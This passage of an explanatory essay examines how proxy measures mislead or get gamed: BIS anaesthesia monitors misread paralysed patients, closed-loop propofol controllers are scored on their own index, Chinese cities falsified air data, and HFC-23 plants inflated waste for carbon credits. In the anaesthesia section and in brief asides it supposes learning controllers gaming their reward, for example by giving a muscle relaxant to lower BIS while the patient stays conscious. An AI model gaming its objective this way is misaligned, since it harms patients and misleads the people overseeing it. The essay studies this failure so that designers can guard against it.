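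The probable reason BIS fails to distinguish unconsciousness from paralysis is that the forehead electrodes also pick up electrical activity from face and scalp muscles, which overlaps with the faster brain waves. Awake people usually have more of both. A formula fitted to people who could move may therefore treat muscle activity as a sign of wakefulness, and give a low value when a drug removes it.

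Other monitors have the same problem. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023), in *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, played the recordings from the BIS experiment into a rival device. Its main index fell below 60 in 17 of 19 trials. The device also gave slightly different results when the researchers replayed the same recording. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2025), in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block*, found that 42 per cent of a third device's readings during paralysis were below 60.

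In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) tested measures that consciousness researchers use instead of the commercial indices. They analysed EEG recordings of six volunteers in three states: awake, awake but paralysed, and paralysed under deep propofol sedation. Researchers usually validate a measure by comparing people who are awake and able to move with people who are sedated. When the sedated people are also paralysed, the groups differ in both consciousness and muscle activity, so a measure of either would pass the test.

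Halder and colleagues therefore trained a program on the ordinary awake state and the sedated state, then had it classify five-second segments from volunteers who were awake but paralysed. When the program used the strength of alpha waves (8 to 13 cycles a second), it wrongly labelled 7 per cent of these segments as unaware. It mislabelled all of them when it used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which reflects how varied and hard to compress the signal is.

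| State | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Alpha power (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 0.84 | −12.27 |
| Awake and paralysed | 0.62 | −12.20 |
| Sedated and paralysed | 0.55 | −11.63 |

Paralysis alone produced most of the fall in complexity, and a cut-off halfway between the awake and sedated values would classify the awake, paralysed volunteers as sedated. Alpha power barely changed with paralysis, but with only six volunteers, the 95 per cent interval for its accuracy ran from 44 to 97 per cent. Alpha waves also respond differently to different anaesthetics, so a measure that works for propofol may fail for another drug. An exploratory search through 55 measures found some that scored even better, but the best of 55 on such a small sample is likely to look better than it is.

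Some evidence points the other way. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* cites studies in which a muscle relaxant barely changed BIS in people whose BIS propofol had already lowered to between 40 and 50. In *Antagonism of neuromuscular blockade but not muscle relaxation affects depth of anaesthesia*, Vasella, Frascarolo and colleagues (2005) similarly found in 40 patients that giving a relaxant did not affect the measured depth, although reversing it did. The B-Aware trial found a benefit from BIS in patients who received muscle relaxants. Halder and colleagues state that BIS explicitly uses muscle activity, but a 2023 reverse-engineered version of the formula does not appear to do so deliberately.

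These findings are compatible with the experiments on awake volunteers, because a deeply anaesthetised person has little muscle activity for a relaxant to remove, so the drug makes little difference to the index. The error is largest when the patient is awake, which is when the anaesthetist most needs a correct reading. It makes no difference to the patient whether the formula includes muscle activity by design or because the electrodes cannot separate it from brain activity.

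### A learning controller for propofol

Several groups have built closed-loop systems, in which a computer reads BIS and adjusts the drug without waiting for the anaesthetist. The controller that Moore and colleagues tested on their 15 volunteers was an early one to use reinforcement learning. Every five seconds it observed how far BIS was from the target and how that gap was changing, then chose one of 15 infusion rates for propofol, from zero to 6 millilitres a minute. Its reward was

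> reward = −|BIS − target|

A reading of 65 with a target of 50 therefore earned −15, and the best possible reward was 0.

The program learned on a simulated patient in 50 million sessions. The simulation tracked propofol as it spread through the body, and a neural network converted the drug's concentration into a BIS value. Moore and colleagues tested the finished program on 1,000 simulated patients with different sensitivities to the drug before they used it on people. The program did not learn further during the human tests.

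With the volunteers, the controller held BIS targets of 40 and 60 for about half an hour each, and the researchers applied a painful electrical stimulus to the thigh partway through. They had aimed to keep BIS within 5 points of the target at least 80 per cent of the time. Their summary gives a median of 85.5 per cent, but the median of the results they list for individual volunteers is 76 per cent. Both figures measure how well the controller tracked the index. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has linked particular values of such scores to better results for patients.

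The reward also did not match what anaesthetists want at the start of an operation. An anaesthetist gives a large first dose to make the patient unconscious quickly, and corrects any excess later. The reward discouraged going below the target, so the controller approached it gradually and took about twelve and a half minutes to reach it. Moore and colleagues suggest using a separate controller for this stage.

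One unplanned event showed that the index can diverge from the goal even without a muscle relaxant. When the researchers raised a volunteer's target from 40 to 60, the controller stopped the propofol and waited for BIS to rise. After ten minutes without the drug, the model predicted that the volunteer would be almost awake, but BIS was still near 40. A researcher called out and shook the volunteer's shoulder, and BIS rose quickly. The volunteer had apparently fallen into natural sleep, as had five of the eight volunteers whose target went up.

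This was harmless in the experiment, and surgery would normally keep a patient from falling into ordinary sleep. But the reward did not distinguish sleep from anaesthesia, so if the target had stayed at 40, a controller giving no propofol to a sleeping volunteer would have earned close to the maximum. A surgeon's cut would wake a sleeping person but usually not one under anaesthesia.

### Scoring the controller on its own target

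In later trials, too, the main measure of a closed-loop system was the index it controlled. Eichhorn (2026), in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*, describes a meta-analysis of 17 trials with 1,898 patients. Its primary outcome was the share of time that BIS stayed within 10 points of the target, which automatic control increased by 17.6 per cent over manual control. In the trial *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, BIS was between 40 and 60 for 84.1 per cent of the time under automatic control and 79.9 per cent under manual control. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* uses time in the same range as its primary outcome, and reports 79.9 per cent under automatic control and 73.6 per cent under manual control.

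These results show that computers are good at holding BIS steady. If BIS accurately measured the depth of anaesthesia in every patient, they would also show that computers give better anaesthesia. But if paralysis, sleep or a particular drug makes the index wrong, the controller still scores well for holding it steady. An anaesthetist who ignores a misleading BIS value because the patient's heart rate is rising would score lower.

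The meta-analysis included some outcomes that do not come from the index. Patients under automatic control were ready to have their breathing tubes removed sooner, which is a real benefit, and received about the same amounts of propofol and of drugs to raise blood pressure. The researchers concluded that automatic control was safer because patients spent less time with BIS below 40 and no more time above 60, but this conclusion relies on BIS to identify anaesthesia that is too deep or too light. Counting cases of awareness would not show whether it was safer, because at the usual rate there would be only two to four cases among 1,898 patients.

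The best evidence on how patients recover comes from trials in which people adjusted the dose. *Postoperative recovery with bispectral index versus anesthetic concentration-guided protocols* (2013) followed patients from B-Unaware and BAG-RECALL. Patients with a BIS target were not ready to leave the recovery room sooner and did not have shorter stays in intensive care. Rates of nausea and vomiting were almost the same in both groups, with an interval for the difference of about 5 percentage points either way. Severe pain was 4.4 points less common with BIS, but the interval ran from 2.3 points more common to 11.1 points less common, so there may be no difference. Mashour and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in nausea or readiness to leave recovery. These results give no sign that aiming for BIS instead of a gas concentration helps patients recover, though they do not rule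 out a benefit from automatic control.

A better measure of brain activity might make automatic control more convincing. *Anesthesia technology precisely controls unconsciousness in animal tests* (Orenstein) describes a system from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital that adjusts propofol every 20 seconds. Its objective is the power of brain rhythms between 20 and 30 cycles a second, which the researchers chose after comparing them with the firing of nerve cells as animals lost consciousness. In nine sessions with two animals, the system kept this power close to its target. The link to nerve cells is a stronger basis for a measure than a fit to behaviour, although the test again judged the controller by how well it met its own target.

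The researchers still need an equivalent scalp measure for people, and muscle activity could interfere with it. In the recordings that Halder and colleagues analysed, paralysis visibly reduced power above about 15 cycles a second in awake volunteers.

### If the controller could also give a muscle relaxant

The systems above adjust only the anaesthetic. Moore and colleagues name muscle relaxation as another possible use of reinforcement learning, and a future system might control both the anaesthetic and the muscle relaxant. No published trial has tested such a system with BIS as its objective, so what follows is an inference from the experiments on awake volunteers.

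Suppose a patient is too lightly anaesthetised, with a BIS of 70 against a target of 50, so the reward is −20. If 15 of the 70 points come from muscle activity, a dose of relaxant would bring BIS down to 55 and the reward up to −5, while the patient remained just as conscious. More propofol would also lower BIS, and it would deepen the anaesthesia. But if the reward also penalised propofol use or low blood pressure, as a sensible designer might want, the relaxant would often get a higher reward. The relaxant would also leave the patient unable to move, which removes one of the anaesthetist's remaining warnings.

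This would be estimator failure under control, because the controller would move the patient into a condition where the index is known to read too low. The loophole would be small in a deeply anaesthetised patient and largest in one close to waking.

Whether a learning controller found this effect would depend on how it was trained. The simulated patient that Moore and colleagues used has no muscle relaxant, so a program could not discover the effect there. It would be more likely to find it in hospital records. Anaesthetists often give a relaxant soon after the first dose of propofol, so the records would contain many cases of BIS falling after a relaxant. A program trained on them could attribute the fall to the relaxant when propofol mostly caused it, and prefer the relaxant even in patients whose muscles contributed little to the index.

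The simplest protection is to prevent the controller from using the relaxant to lower BIS. A separate controller could adjust the relaxant using a device that stimulates a nerve and measures the muscle's twitch. When the anaesthetic is a gas, the designer could also require a minimum exhaled concentration, such as 0.7 MAC. A muscle relaxant doesn't raise that concentration, so the controller would have to keep giving the anaesthetic even when BIS was already on target.

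## Air quality: clean-day counts or monitor readings

Chinese city officials, unlike anyone in the anaesthesia trials, stood to gain from false readings, because the central government used air-quality figures to assess them and their promotion depended partly on the results. In the 2000s the main figure was a derived quantity, the number of days in the year on which an air pollution index was 100 or below. From 2013 the government put more weight on pollutant concentrations at monitoring stations, which are much closer to raw measurements. Some officials gamed the figures under each system.

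### How cities counted blue-sky days

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, describe how the index worked. Each city measured sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and PM10, which means airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. It averaged each pollutant over the day and over all its stations, then converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 500. For PM10 between 50 and 350 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), the conversion was

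> index = 50 + (PM10 − 50) ÷ 2

The highest of the three results became the city's index for the day. For example, 152 µg/m³ of PM10, 100 of sulphur dioxide and 60 of nitrogen dioxide convert to 101, 75 and 60, so the city would report 101. A day with an index of 100 or below counted as a "blue-sky day".

From 2003, a city needed blue-sky days for 80 per cent of the year to qualify for a national "model city" award, and from 2007 it needed 85 per cent. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, describe a second incentive, an annual assessment of 113 cities. Between 2006 and 2010 it gave each city up to 20 points for air quality:

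> points = 20 × (share of blue-sky days − 30%) ÷ 55%

A city with less than 30 per cent blue-sky days got no points, and one with more than 85 per cent got all 20. Between those thresholds, each extra blue-sky day earned about 0.1 points. The table applies this scoring to three invented days on which a city makes its air cleaner.

| Day | PM10 (µg/m³) | Index | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the cut-off | 152 → 150 | 101 → 100 | 0.1 |
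| Very dirty | 420 → 160 | 300 → 105 | 0 |
| Already below the cut-off | 148 → 52 | 99 → 51 | 0 |

The city gains a clean day by removing 2 µg/m³ on the first day but gains nothing by removing 260 on the second. If the objective were the year's average concentration, the second reduction would count 130 times as much as the first. An honest official trying to raise the clean-day count would concentrate on days near the cut-off, and so would a learning controller with that count as its objective. A dishonest official would only have to under-report the first day's figure by a little over 1 per cent.

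The number of clean days can also rise while the air on those days gets dirtier. Beijing reported 274 blue-sky days in 2008 and 285 in 2009, but Chen and colleagues calculate that the average pollution index on those days rose from 66 to 71 (their 2009 data end in October).

The index also had a validity problem, because until 2012 China's standards did not cover PM2.5, the finer particles that seriously harm health. Dialogue Earth's *Battle of the blue skies* reports a comparison by Steven Andrews, an early critic of the Beijing figures. The city had rated its air "good" or "excellent" almost 80 per cent of the time over two years, while a monitor on the roof of the American embassy showed "hazardous" air more often than good. The embassy measured PM2.5, so the two ratings could disagree widely even if the city reported its measurements honestly.

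### Too few days at 101

Chen and colleagues looked for falsification in the daily air pollution reports of 37 large cities from 2000 to 2009. The cities reported an index of 99 on 1,367 occasions, 100 on 1,005 and 101 on only 509. If the reports were accurate, the count should not drop so suddenly just above 100, a number that regulators chose.

The number of reports also jumped from 1,408 at an index of 50 to 2,034 at 51, but the index formula can explain that jump. One index point covers 1 µg/m³ of PM10 below 50 and 2 µg/m³ above it, so more days fall on each point above 50. The PM10 conversion doesn't change at 100, so it can't explain the break there. Chen and colleagues also converted the index back into PM10, and the break was still there at 150 µg/m³, which is equivalent to an index of 100.

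Ghanem and Zhang had confidential data on the concentrations themselves, for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They used a test devised by the economist Justin McCrary, which separately estimates how common readings are just below and just above the cut-off, then checks whether the estimates match. For PM10, the estimates differed significantly in 61 cities, or 55 per cent of the sample. Chance alone would produce about six such cities at the significance level they used. They found no evidence of a gap for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely kept a city from recording a blue-sky day.

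Some cities did close factories to meet their targets, but closures would produce a broad cluster of days below 100, without a sharp break at the cut-off. Weather accounts for a large part of the daily variation in PM10, so a city aiming for 95 will sometimes get 90 and sometimes 103. This is a strong argument, although Ghanem and Zhang still describe their results as suggestive because they had no independent measurements.

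Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) later estimated in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* that Beijing had manipulated between 4 and 16.8 per cent of its reported blue-sky days, depending on the year. In a year with 285 of them, that would be 11 to 48 days. The index still contained information, since Chen and colleagues found that it was correlated with visibility and satellite measurements.

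### What automatic reporting revealed

Tests for a break at the cut-off can't detect every kind of falsification. If a city subtracted the same amount from every reading, the whole distribution would shift and no break would appear.

A city could also, more subtly, discard the worst hours of a day and blame faulty equipment, because a daily PM10 average needed only 12 hours of valid data. Suppose PM10 is 100 µg/m³ for half the day and 220 for the other half. The true average is 160, an index of 105. Without the 12 dirty hours, the average is 100 and the index is 75, which moves the day from above the cut-off to well below it. This is formula exploitation, because every remaining reading is accurate.

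Local bureaus used to collect the stations' data and submit them without outside validation. Between 2012 and 2014, the government connected the stations to a system that sent their readings to Beijing in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compares reported PM10 just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. The cities kept the same equipment and method for measuring PM10, so a sudden change should come from the reporting.

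Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 µg/m³, or 35 per cent of the average after the switch. This is equivalent to 17.5 index points, far more than the one point a city would need to turn 101 into 100. Greenstone and colleagues found a significant increase in 33 of the 74 cities they could analyse individually, and in 12 cities the estimate was above 75 µg/m³. The readings stayed higher over the following year.

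Many cities made the switch on 1 January, in the most polluted season, so part of the jump could have been real. Greenstone and colleagues adjusted for the month and the weather, and checked satellite data. Neither the satellite data nor the monitors at American consulates showed a jump. Nitrogen dioxide readings, which officials had little reason to falsify, rose by only 6 per cent. The clustering of PM10 readings at the thresholds also disappeared.

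The minimum number of hourly readings needed for a daily average rose from 12 to 20 at the same time. In the example above, a city could now discard only four dirty hours, which would give an average of 148 and an index of 99, so the day would still pass. The stricter minimum would therefore not have been enough without real-time reporting, which lets Beijing see a reading before anyone can discard it.

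The two methods give different answers about which cities falsified most. Ghanem and Zhang found stronger evidence of falsification in richer cities, while Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer ones. The studies cover different years, and McCrary's test measures confidence that a break exists rather than how much pollution a city concealed. The jump in reported pollution when monitoring was automated is a better guide to the amount concealed.

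### Cotton in the air intake

Automatic reporting protects a reading as it travels from the instrument to Beijing, but people can still tamper with the air that enters the instrument. In early 2016, officials in Xi'an, a large city in north-west China, blocked the air intakes of stations that already reported automatically every hour.

Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) describes how Li Sen, who ran air monitoring in the Chang'an district, and three subordinates stuffed cotton into the sampling equipment. Court papers list 28 acts of tampering in February and early March. Li testified that the head of the district's environmental bureau had given orders "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". According to a case brief on InforMEA, a database of environmental law, Li had kept a key to the station and memorised the password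 when the station moved to a new roof. Two of the subordinates later deleted surveillance footage.

The court compared the station's PM10 readings with those of its neighbours:

| Time in March 2016 | Chang'an station (µg/m³) | Nearby stations, average (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March, 7 p.m. to 10 p.m. | 361 → 213 | 316 → 361 |
| 6 March, 4 p.m. to 5 p.m. | 188 → 426 | 318 → 310 |
| 6 March, 5 p.m. to 7 p.m. | 426 → 309 | 310 → 304 |

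This is measurement tampering, because the readings changed without a matching change in the air. The national monitoring centre noticed the low figures during an audit on 5 March. Another Xi'an station, in the Yanliang district, recorded about 15 µg/m³ of PM2.5 while other sites in the district recorded more than four times as much. In June 2017 a court sentenced seven people from the two districts to between 15 and 22 months in prison.

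Caixin's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that China's highest court and prosecutors had made tampering with monitoring equipment a crime. In March 2017 Zhang Wenqing, head of the environmental bureau in Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, still asked an official to find ways to "beautify" the data. China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* reports that the people who did the tampering were promised 3,000 yuan (about $460) a month and received masks, hats, helmets and gloves to hide their identities. Shine's *North China city criticized for environmental offenses* reports nearly 100 acts of interference at six stations between April 2017 and March 2018. A court convicted 16 people, including Zhang.

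If one bureau can send people to all six stations, they give much less protection than six independent instruments would. In Xi'an, the false readings were exposed by neighbouring stations that had not been tampered with. In Linfen, the interference went on for almost a year before the national centre reported abnormal data. Both cases came to light because the data looked odd. Officials who lowered their readings by a steady 5 per cent might have escaped notice, and no one can tell from the convictions how common that is.

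In 2026, regulators found similar tricks in vehicle testing. One company had to show a vehicle's engine oil temperature during an exhaust test, and its staff put the temperature sensor in a container of hot water, which gave a reading above 80°C (Datong Ecology and Environment Bureau, penalty decision, *行政处罚决定书*, 2026). At a second company, the bureau found oil temperatures above 80°C recorded for four vehicles although nobody had inserted the sensor. Inspectors found these cases by comparing the test data with video of the tests. The Ecology and Environment Bureau in Changzhi, another city in Shanxi province, warned testing companies in an open letter, *致机动车排放领域第三方机构的一封信*, that regulators now also use AI to screen for fraud.

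### Cleaning only the air around the monitor

An official can also clean the air next to the instrument, for instance by spraying mist near the station. Greenstone and colleagues mention press reports of this but suspect that it was less common than misreporting. In the notation from the start, cotton interferes with *h*, the instrument's response to the air. Mist that removes dust leaves *h* intact but changes the small part of *s* that the instrument can detect, so the reading may be correct for the air at the intake and wrong for the city.

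Suppose a city of 200 square kilometres has six monitoring stations, and sprayers lower PM10 by 30 µg/m³ within 100 metres of each. The city's reported average falls by 30 µg/m³. The sprayed area is about 0.19 square kilometres, or 0.1 per cent of the city, so the true citywide average falls by only about 0.03 µg/m³. Taking the average or median of the stations helped when a single thermometer was heated, but it doesn't help here because sprayers surround all six stations.

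Chinese law treats blocking a monitor's inlet and cleaning the air around it alike. The national rules in Changzhou Ecology and Environment Bureau's *环境监测数据弄虚作假行为判定及处理办法* define tampering to include blocking, plugging or spraying that interferes with the sampling inlet or its immediate surroundings. That makes sense for punishing fraud, but the two methods need different safeguards. A lock or a sealed intake can stop someone inserting cotton. To detect local cleaning, inspectors need measurements from other places, such as from mobile monitors whose locations the city doesn't know in advance.

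Cleaning the air around a monitor is not always fraud. A city that moves a bus depot away from a monitor improves the air for the people who live nearby, and American local governments have made real improvements near monitors whose readings failed the standard. These efforts do harm when they replace work on dirtier places that have no monitor. A ventilation controller could make the same mistake, without any intent to deceive, by directing fresh air at the one sensor that determines its reward.

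### Monitors that run one day in six

Polluters can also exploit the days when monitors are off. Many American stations that measure particles don't run every day, because someone has to change filters and send them to a laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to publish the sampling dates for the coming year on its website. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied stations that ran every sixth day, using satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around them on sampling days and off days.

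The satellite detected 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days. The gap was over 7 per cent when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. The gap disappeared when a station closed, and there was no six-day pattern around stations that sampled daily. These checks make coincidence unlikely. Zou found that local governments were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day, which suggests that some of them helped to cut pollution on those days.

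Every reading in this case can be accurate. If a county averaged 14.5 µg/m³ of PM2.5 on monitored days and 7 per cent more on other days, it would have met the limit of 15 that applied at the time, although its true average was about 15.3.

In September 2025, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* reported a similar problem in newer data. From 2014 to 2020, estimated PM2.5 was about 9 per cent higher when one-in-three-day stations were off. At stations meant to run every day, it was 4 per cent higher during outages. The analysis of one-in-six-day stations was inconclusive, so the audit doesn't directly confirm Zou's result.

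The auditors found worse air on unmonitored days at 151 of 423 intermittent stations, but at only 22 of 609 daily ones. Of the stations with worse air on unmonitored days, 18 per cent would have failed the standard instead of meeting it if the estimated gap between monitored and unmonitored days were included. The auditors stress that these results do not prove deliberate cheating at any particular station.

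The EPA has restricted who receives the schedule, as the auditors recommended, and has agreed to screen stations regularly against other estimates. Restricting the schedule is probably the weaker remedy. Local monitoring agencies still receive it, and their governments face penalties if an area fails. Anyone who sees a station run on a three-day cycle can also work out the next date. Daily sampling would remove the pattern, but it costs about $41,000 a year per station, compared with $21,000 for sampling one day in six, according to EPA figures that Zou cites. A random schedule would keep the number of samples low but be harder to administer.

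### Satellites as a check

Satellite estimates revealed the gap on unmonitored days and helped confirm the underreporting in China, but they are much more derived than the readings they check. The satellite measures how much sunlight particles block in the whole column of air beneath it. Researchers then need a model that accounts for humidity, wind and other weather to convert that measurement into street-level PM10. Chen and colleagues cite work in India and the United States in which the satellite measure, corrected for weather, captured 70 per cent of the variation in PM10.

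Clouds also block the satellites' view. Chen and colleagues had usable satellite data for only half of their city-days. One of the satellites passes over at about 10:30 a.m., so it too samples the air intermittently.

Some estimates also depend partly on the monitors. The EPA auditors used a data set that combines satellite measurements with weather data and readings from monitoring stations. Greenstone and colleagues trained a neural network on data from after automation to estimate what Chinese cities should have reported before it. Their average estimate was 29 per cent above the official figures. That correction assumes that the later readings had not been manipulated, but some had, as in Xi'an and Linfen.

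These weaknesses matter less when researchers compare one day or month with another at the same place. A model that overestimates pollution by 10 per cent both before and after automation will still show whether the air changed on the day of the switch. The weaknesses would matter more if the satellite estimate became the target. A factory could then delay its emissions until the satellite had passed, and an official would benefit from any weather that made the model underestimate pollution. One advantage of the satellite estimates so far is that no city's score has depended on them.

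## Carbon credits for HFC-23: tonnes of CO2-equivalent or kilograms of gas

Under a UN climate scheme of the 2000s, chemical companies could earn extra money by making more of the greenhouse gas HFC-23, even if their meters were accurate. Officials in Xi'an, by contrast, had to interfere with instruments to get better figures. The UN scheme paid for tonnes of CO2-equivalent, a derived quantity that puts different greenhouse gases on one scale.

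### One scale for many gases

Greenhouse gases differ in how much heat each kilogram traps and in how long they stay in the air. The global warming potential (GWP) of a gas combines the two:

> GWP = warming effect of 1 kg of the gas, summed over a chosen period ÷ warming effect of 1 kg of CO2, summed over the same period

The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, calculates GWP over 100 years. HFC-23, an industrial waste gas, has a very high GWP because it traps heat strongly and breaks down slowly. The Scientific Assessment Panel (2025), which advises the countries in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, gives it a lifetime of 228 years. The fraction of a pulse left in the air after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/228), so 64 per cent remains after a century. The panel puts the GWP at 14,700. In the 2000s the Kyoto Protocol used an older estimate of 11,700.

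Multiplying the mass of a gas by its GWP gives tonnes of CO2-equivalent. A country with a target in this unit can get the same credit for destroying one tonne of HFC-23 as for cutting 11,700 tonnes of CO2, so it can choose whichever is cheaper. Separate targets for each gas would not allow that choice. The 100-year period used to calculate GWP matters more for short-lived gases such as methane, and scientists have proposed other measures for them.

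### How plants earned credits

Factories make HFC-23 unintentionally when they produce HCFC-22, a refrigerant and the raw material for non-stick coatings. They typically make 10 to 30 kilograms of it per tonne of HCFC-22, a waste rate of 1 to 3 per cent, according to the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency (2024). Operators can lower the waste rate by adjusting the process, but not to zero. Burning can destroy more than 99 per cent of the remaining gas, but plants in developing countries usually released it because nobody required or paid them to burn it.

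The Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of CO2-equivalent they kept out of the air. Polluters in rich countries could buy these credits instead of cutting their own emissions. Nineteen HCFC-22 plants joined, 11 in China and five in India, and by 2010 they had earned more than half of all the credits issued.

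A credit for avoided emissions needs a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project. This is an unobserved quantity, since no instrument can read the emissions of a plant in a world without the scheme. The CDM Executive Board's *Revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001* assumed that plants would have released all the HFC-23 that no law required them to destroy:

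> credits = (HFC-23 destroyed − HFC-23 the law already required the plant to destroy) × 11,700 − emissions caused by the destruction

The board had foreseen that companies might make more waste to destroy it, so it set two limits. A plant could claim credits only up to a cut-off waste rate, which was its lowest annual rate in the three most recent years up to 2004, capped at 3 per cent. It could also claim only for HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual level in those years. Each plant measured the gas with two flow meters and had to report the lower reading.

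### What a tonne was worth

Schneider, Graichen and Matz (2005), in *Implications of the CDM on other Conventions*, put the cost of destroying HFC-23 at $4 to $6 per kilogram and the price of a credit at $5 to $15. At $5 per kilogram, destroying one tonne cost $5,000 and earned 11,700 credits, worth $117,000 at $10 each. Burning that tonne also produced about 0.63 tonnes of CO2, which reduced the payment by less than one credit.

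The next table shows what this meant per tonne of HCFC-22, which sold for $1,100 to $2,400. It excludes taxes and payments to other investors.

| Waste rate | HFC-23 destroyed | Credits | Revenue at $10 | Cost at $5 per kg | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 kg | 351 | $3,510 | $150 | $3,360 |
| 1.5% | 15 kg | 175.5 | $1,755 | $75 | $1,680 |

A plant could earn more from credits for its waste gas than from selling its product. In India, Gujarat Fluorochemicals reported $187 million from credits in the financial year 2012 and $15.5 million from selling refrigerant. A plant that halved its waste rate would have given up $1,680 in credits per tonne of HCFC-22. The 15 kilograms of waste avoided would have saved roughly €15 in raw materials, which cost about €1 per kilogram of HCFC-22. China took 65 per cent of the credit revenue in tax, but the remainder was still far larger than the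 saving.

Making extra HFC-23 and burning nearly all of it does little direct harm to the climate. The harm comes from selling the credits, because the buyers can then emit 11,700 tonnes of CO2 for each tonne of HFC-23 that the plant would not otherwise have made.

### Waste rates with and without credits

A plant that reached its HCFC-22 limit early could earn no more credits until its next crediting year, whatever its waste rate. Two plants were in this position for a whole monitoring period, so the same equipment can be compared with and without the reward. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits, and that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they produced.

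One of the two plants, Changshu Haike in China, had a waste rate between 1.64 and 1.87 per cent from 2002 to 2004, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to change the crediting rule. From December 2008 to April 2009, when no credits were available, the rate averaged 1.1 per cent while HCFC-22 output stayed in its usual range. The plant's cut-off was 1.64 per cent. If it would have run at 1.1 per cent without the scheme, about a third of its credits (0.54 ÷ 1.64) were for gas it had no other reason to make. The other plant, Quimobásicos in Mexico, also ran well below its cut-off in the period without credits.

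Two plants are a small sample, but the records of the others fit the same explanation. Changshu 3F, another Chinese plant, had a cut-off of 2.88 per cent and waste rates of 2.90 per cent in 2007 and 2.89 per cent in each of the next three years. Eleven plants stayed at or just above their cut-offs, although waste rates had varied much more before the scheme. A plant earned nothing for extra waste above the cut-off, but lost about $117 for each kilogram of waste it avoided below it. The board meant the cut-off as an upper limit, but many operators had good reason to treat it as a target. Chinese cities' pollution reports clustered at the blue-sky threshold for a similar reason.

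Output followed the limits too. Zhonghao Chenguang, also in China, made a steady 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached the amount eligible for credits. It then cut production and shut down in April 2008. It restarted on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year.

Events in Russia showed that the limits did restrain the gaming. Russian plants earned credits under Joint Implementation, a similar Kyoto scheme for industrialised countries. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that two projects sharply increased their waste gas in 2011, after the limits on creditable waste were removed. Waste rates had been around 1 per cent before the projects began, and one plant's rose above 4 per cent, which meant that about three-quarters of its waste gas was surplus.

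All this exploits the formula, since it works even when the meters are accurate. The scheme's own experts investigated, and the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* confirmed the allegations about specific plants but found that some others behaved in the opposite way. It suggested that plants might stop at their output limit because they scheduled annual maintenance then. It also identified a measurement loophole that let a company test the concentration of HFC-23 in its waste several times and report whichever result it preferred.

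### Would a target in kilograms have helped?

If the board had paid $117 per kilogram of HFC-23 destroyed, instead of paying per tonne of CO2-equivalent, every plant would have received the same money and had the same reason to keep its waste rate up. For a single gas, the GWP is a constant multiplier, so it cannot change which actions raise the score.

The choice of unit determined how much money was at stake. The credit price reflected what buyers would pay to avoid cutting CO2, and counting each tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of CO2 applied that price to a gas that was very cheap to destroy. If a fund had instead paid $6 per kilogram destroyed, against a cost of $5, a plant that produced HFC-23 at 3 per cent of its HCFC-22 output rather than 1.5 per cent would have gained $15 per tonne of HCFC-22, about the value of the wasted materials. Plants would have had little reason to use the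 loophole, though it would still have existed.

A target in kilograms emitted reverses the incentive. The table compares two waste rates at a plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and destroys 99 per cent of its HFC-23.

| | Waste rate 1.5% | Waste rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 made (tonnes) | 150 | 300 |
| HFC-23 destroyed (tonnes) | 148.5 | 297 |
| HFC-23 emitted (tonnes) | 1.5 | 3 |

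The wasteful plant scores twice as well on tonnes destroyed but twice as badly on tonnes emitted. Converting either row to CO2-equivalent doesn't change the comparison, so the choice of what to count caused more harm than the conversion. Similarly, a cleaning robot rewarded for each gram of dirt it collects would have a reason to spill some, even if it weighed the dirt accurately.

A limit on emissions also needs no counterfactual baseline, because an inspector can compare the plant's emissions directly with the limit. But somebody has to impose the limit and pay for the equipment. Developing countries had no emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol, so the scheme offered them credits instead.

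### The case for the scheme

Scientific American's *U.N. Body Probes Cases of Paying Greenhouse Gas Emitters* reports that Clifford Mahlung, who chaired the scheme's board, defended the large number of credits by pointing to HFC-23's potency. That potency justifies the factor of 11,700 for gas that a plant would have released without the scheme, but it doesn't address the charge that plants made some of the gas to earn credits.

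The World Bank had contracted to buy about 130 million credits from two of the Chinese projects. Szabo reports in *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants* that the bank called its critics' analysis "narrow and simplistic". The bank argued that plants outside the scheme were less efficient, that credits earned less than HCFC-22 sales, and that no other money was available to pay for destroying HFC-23.

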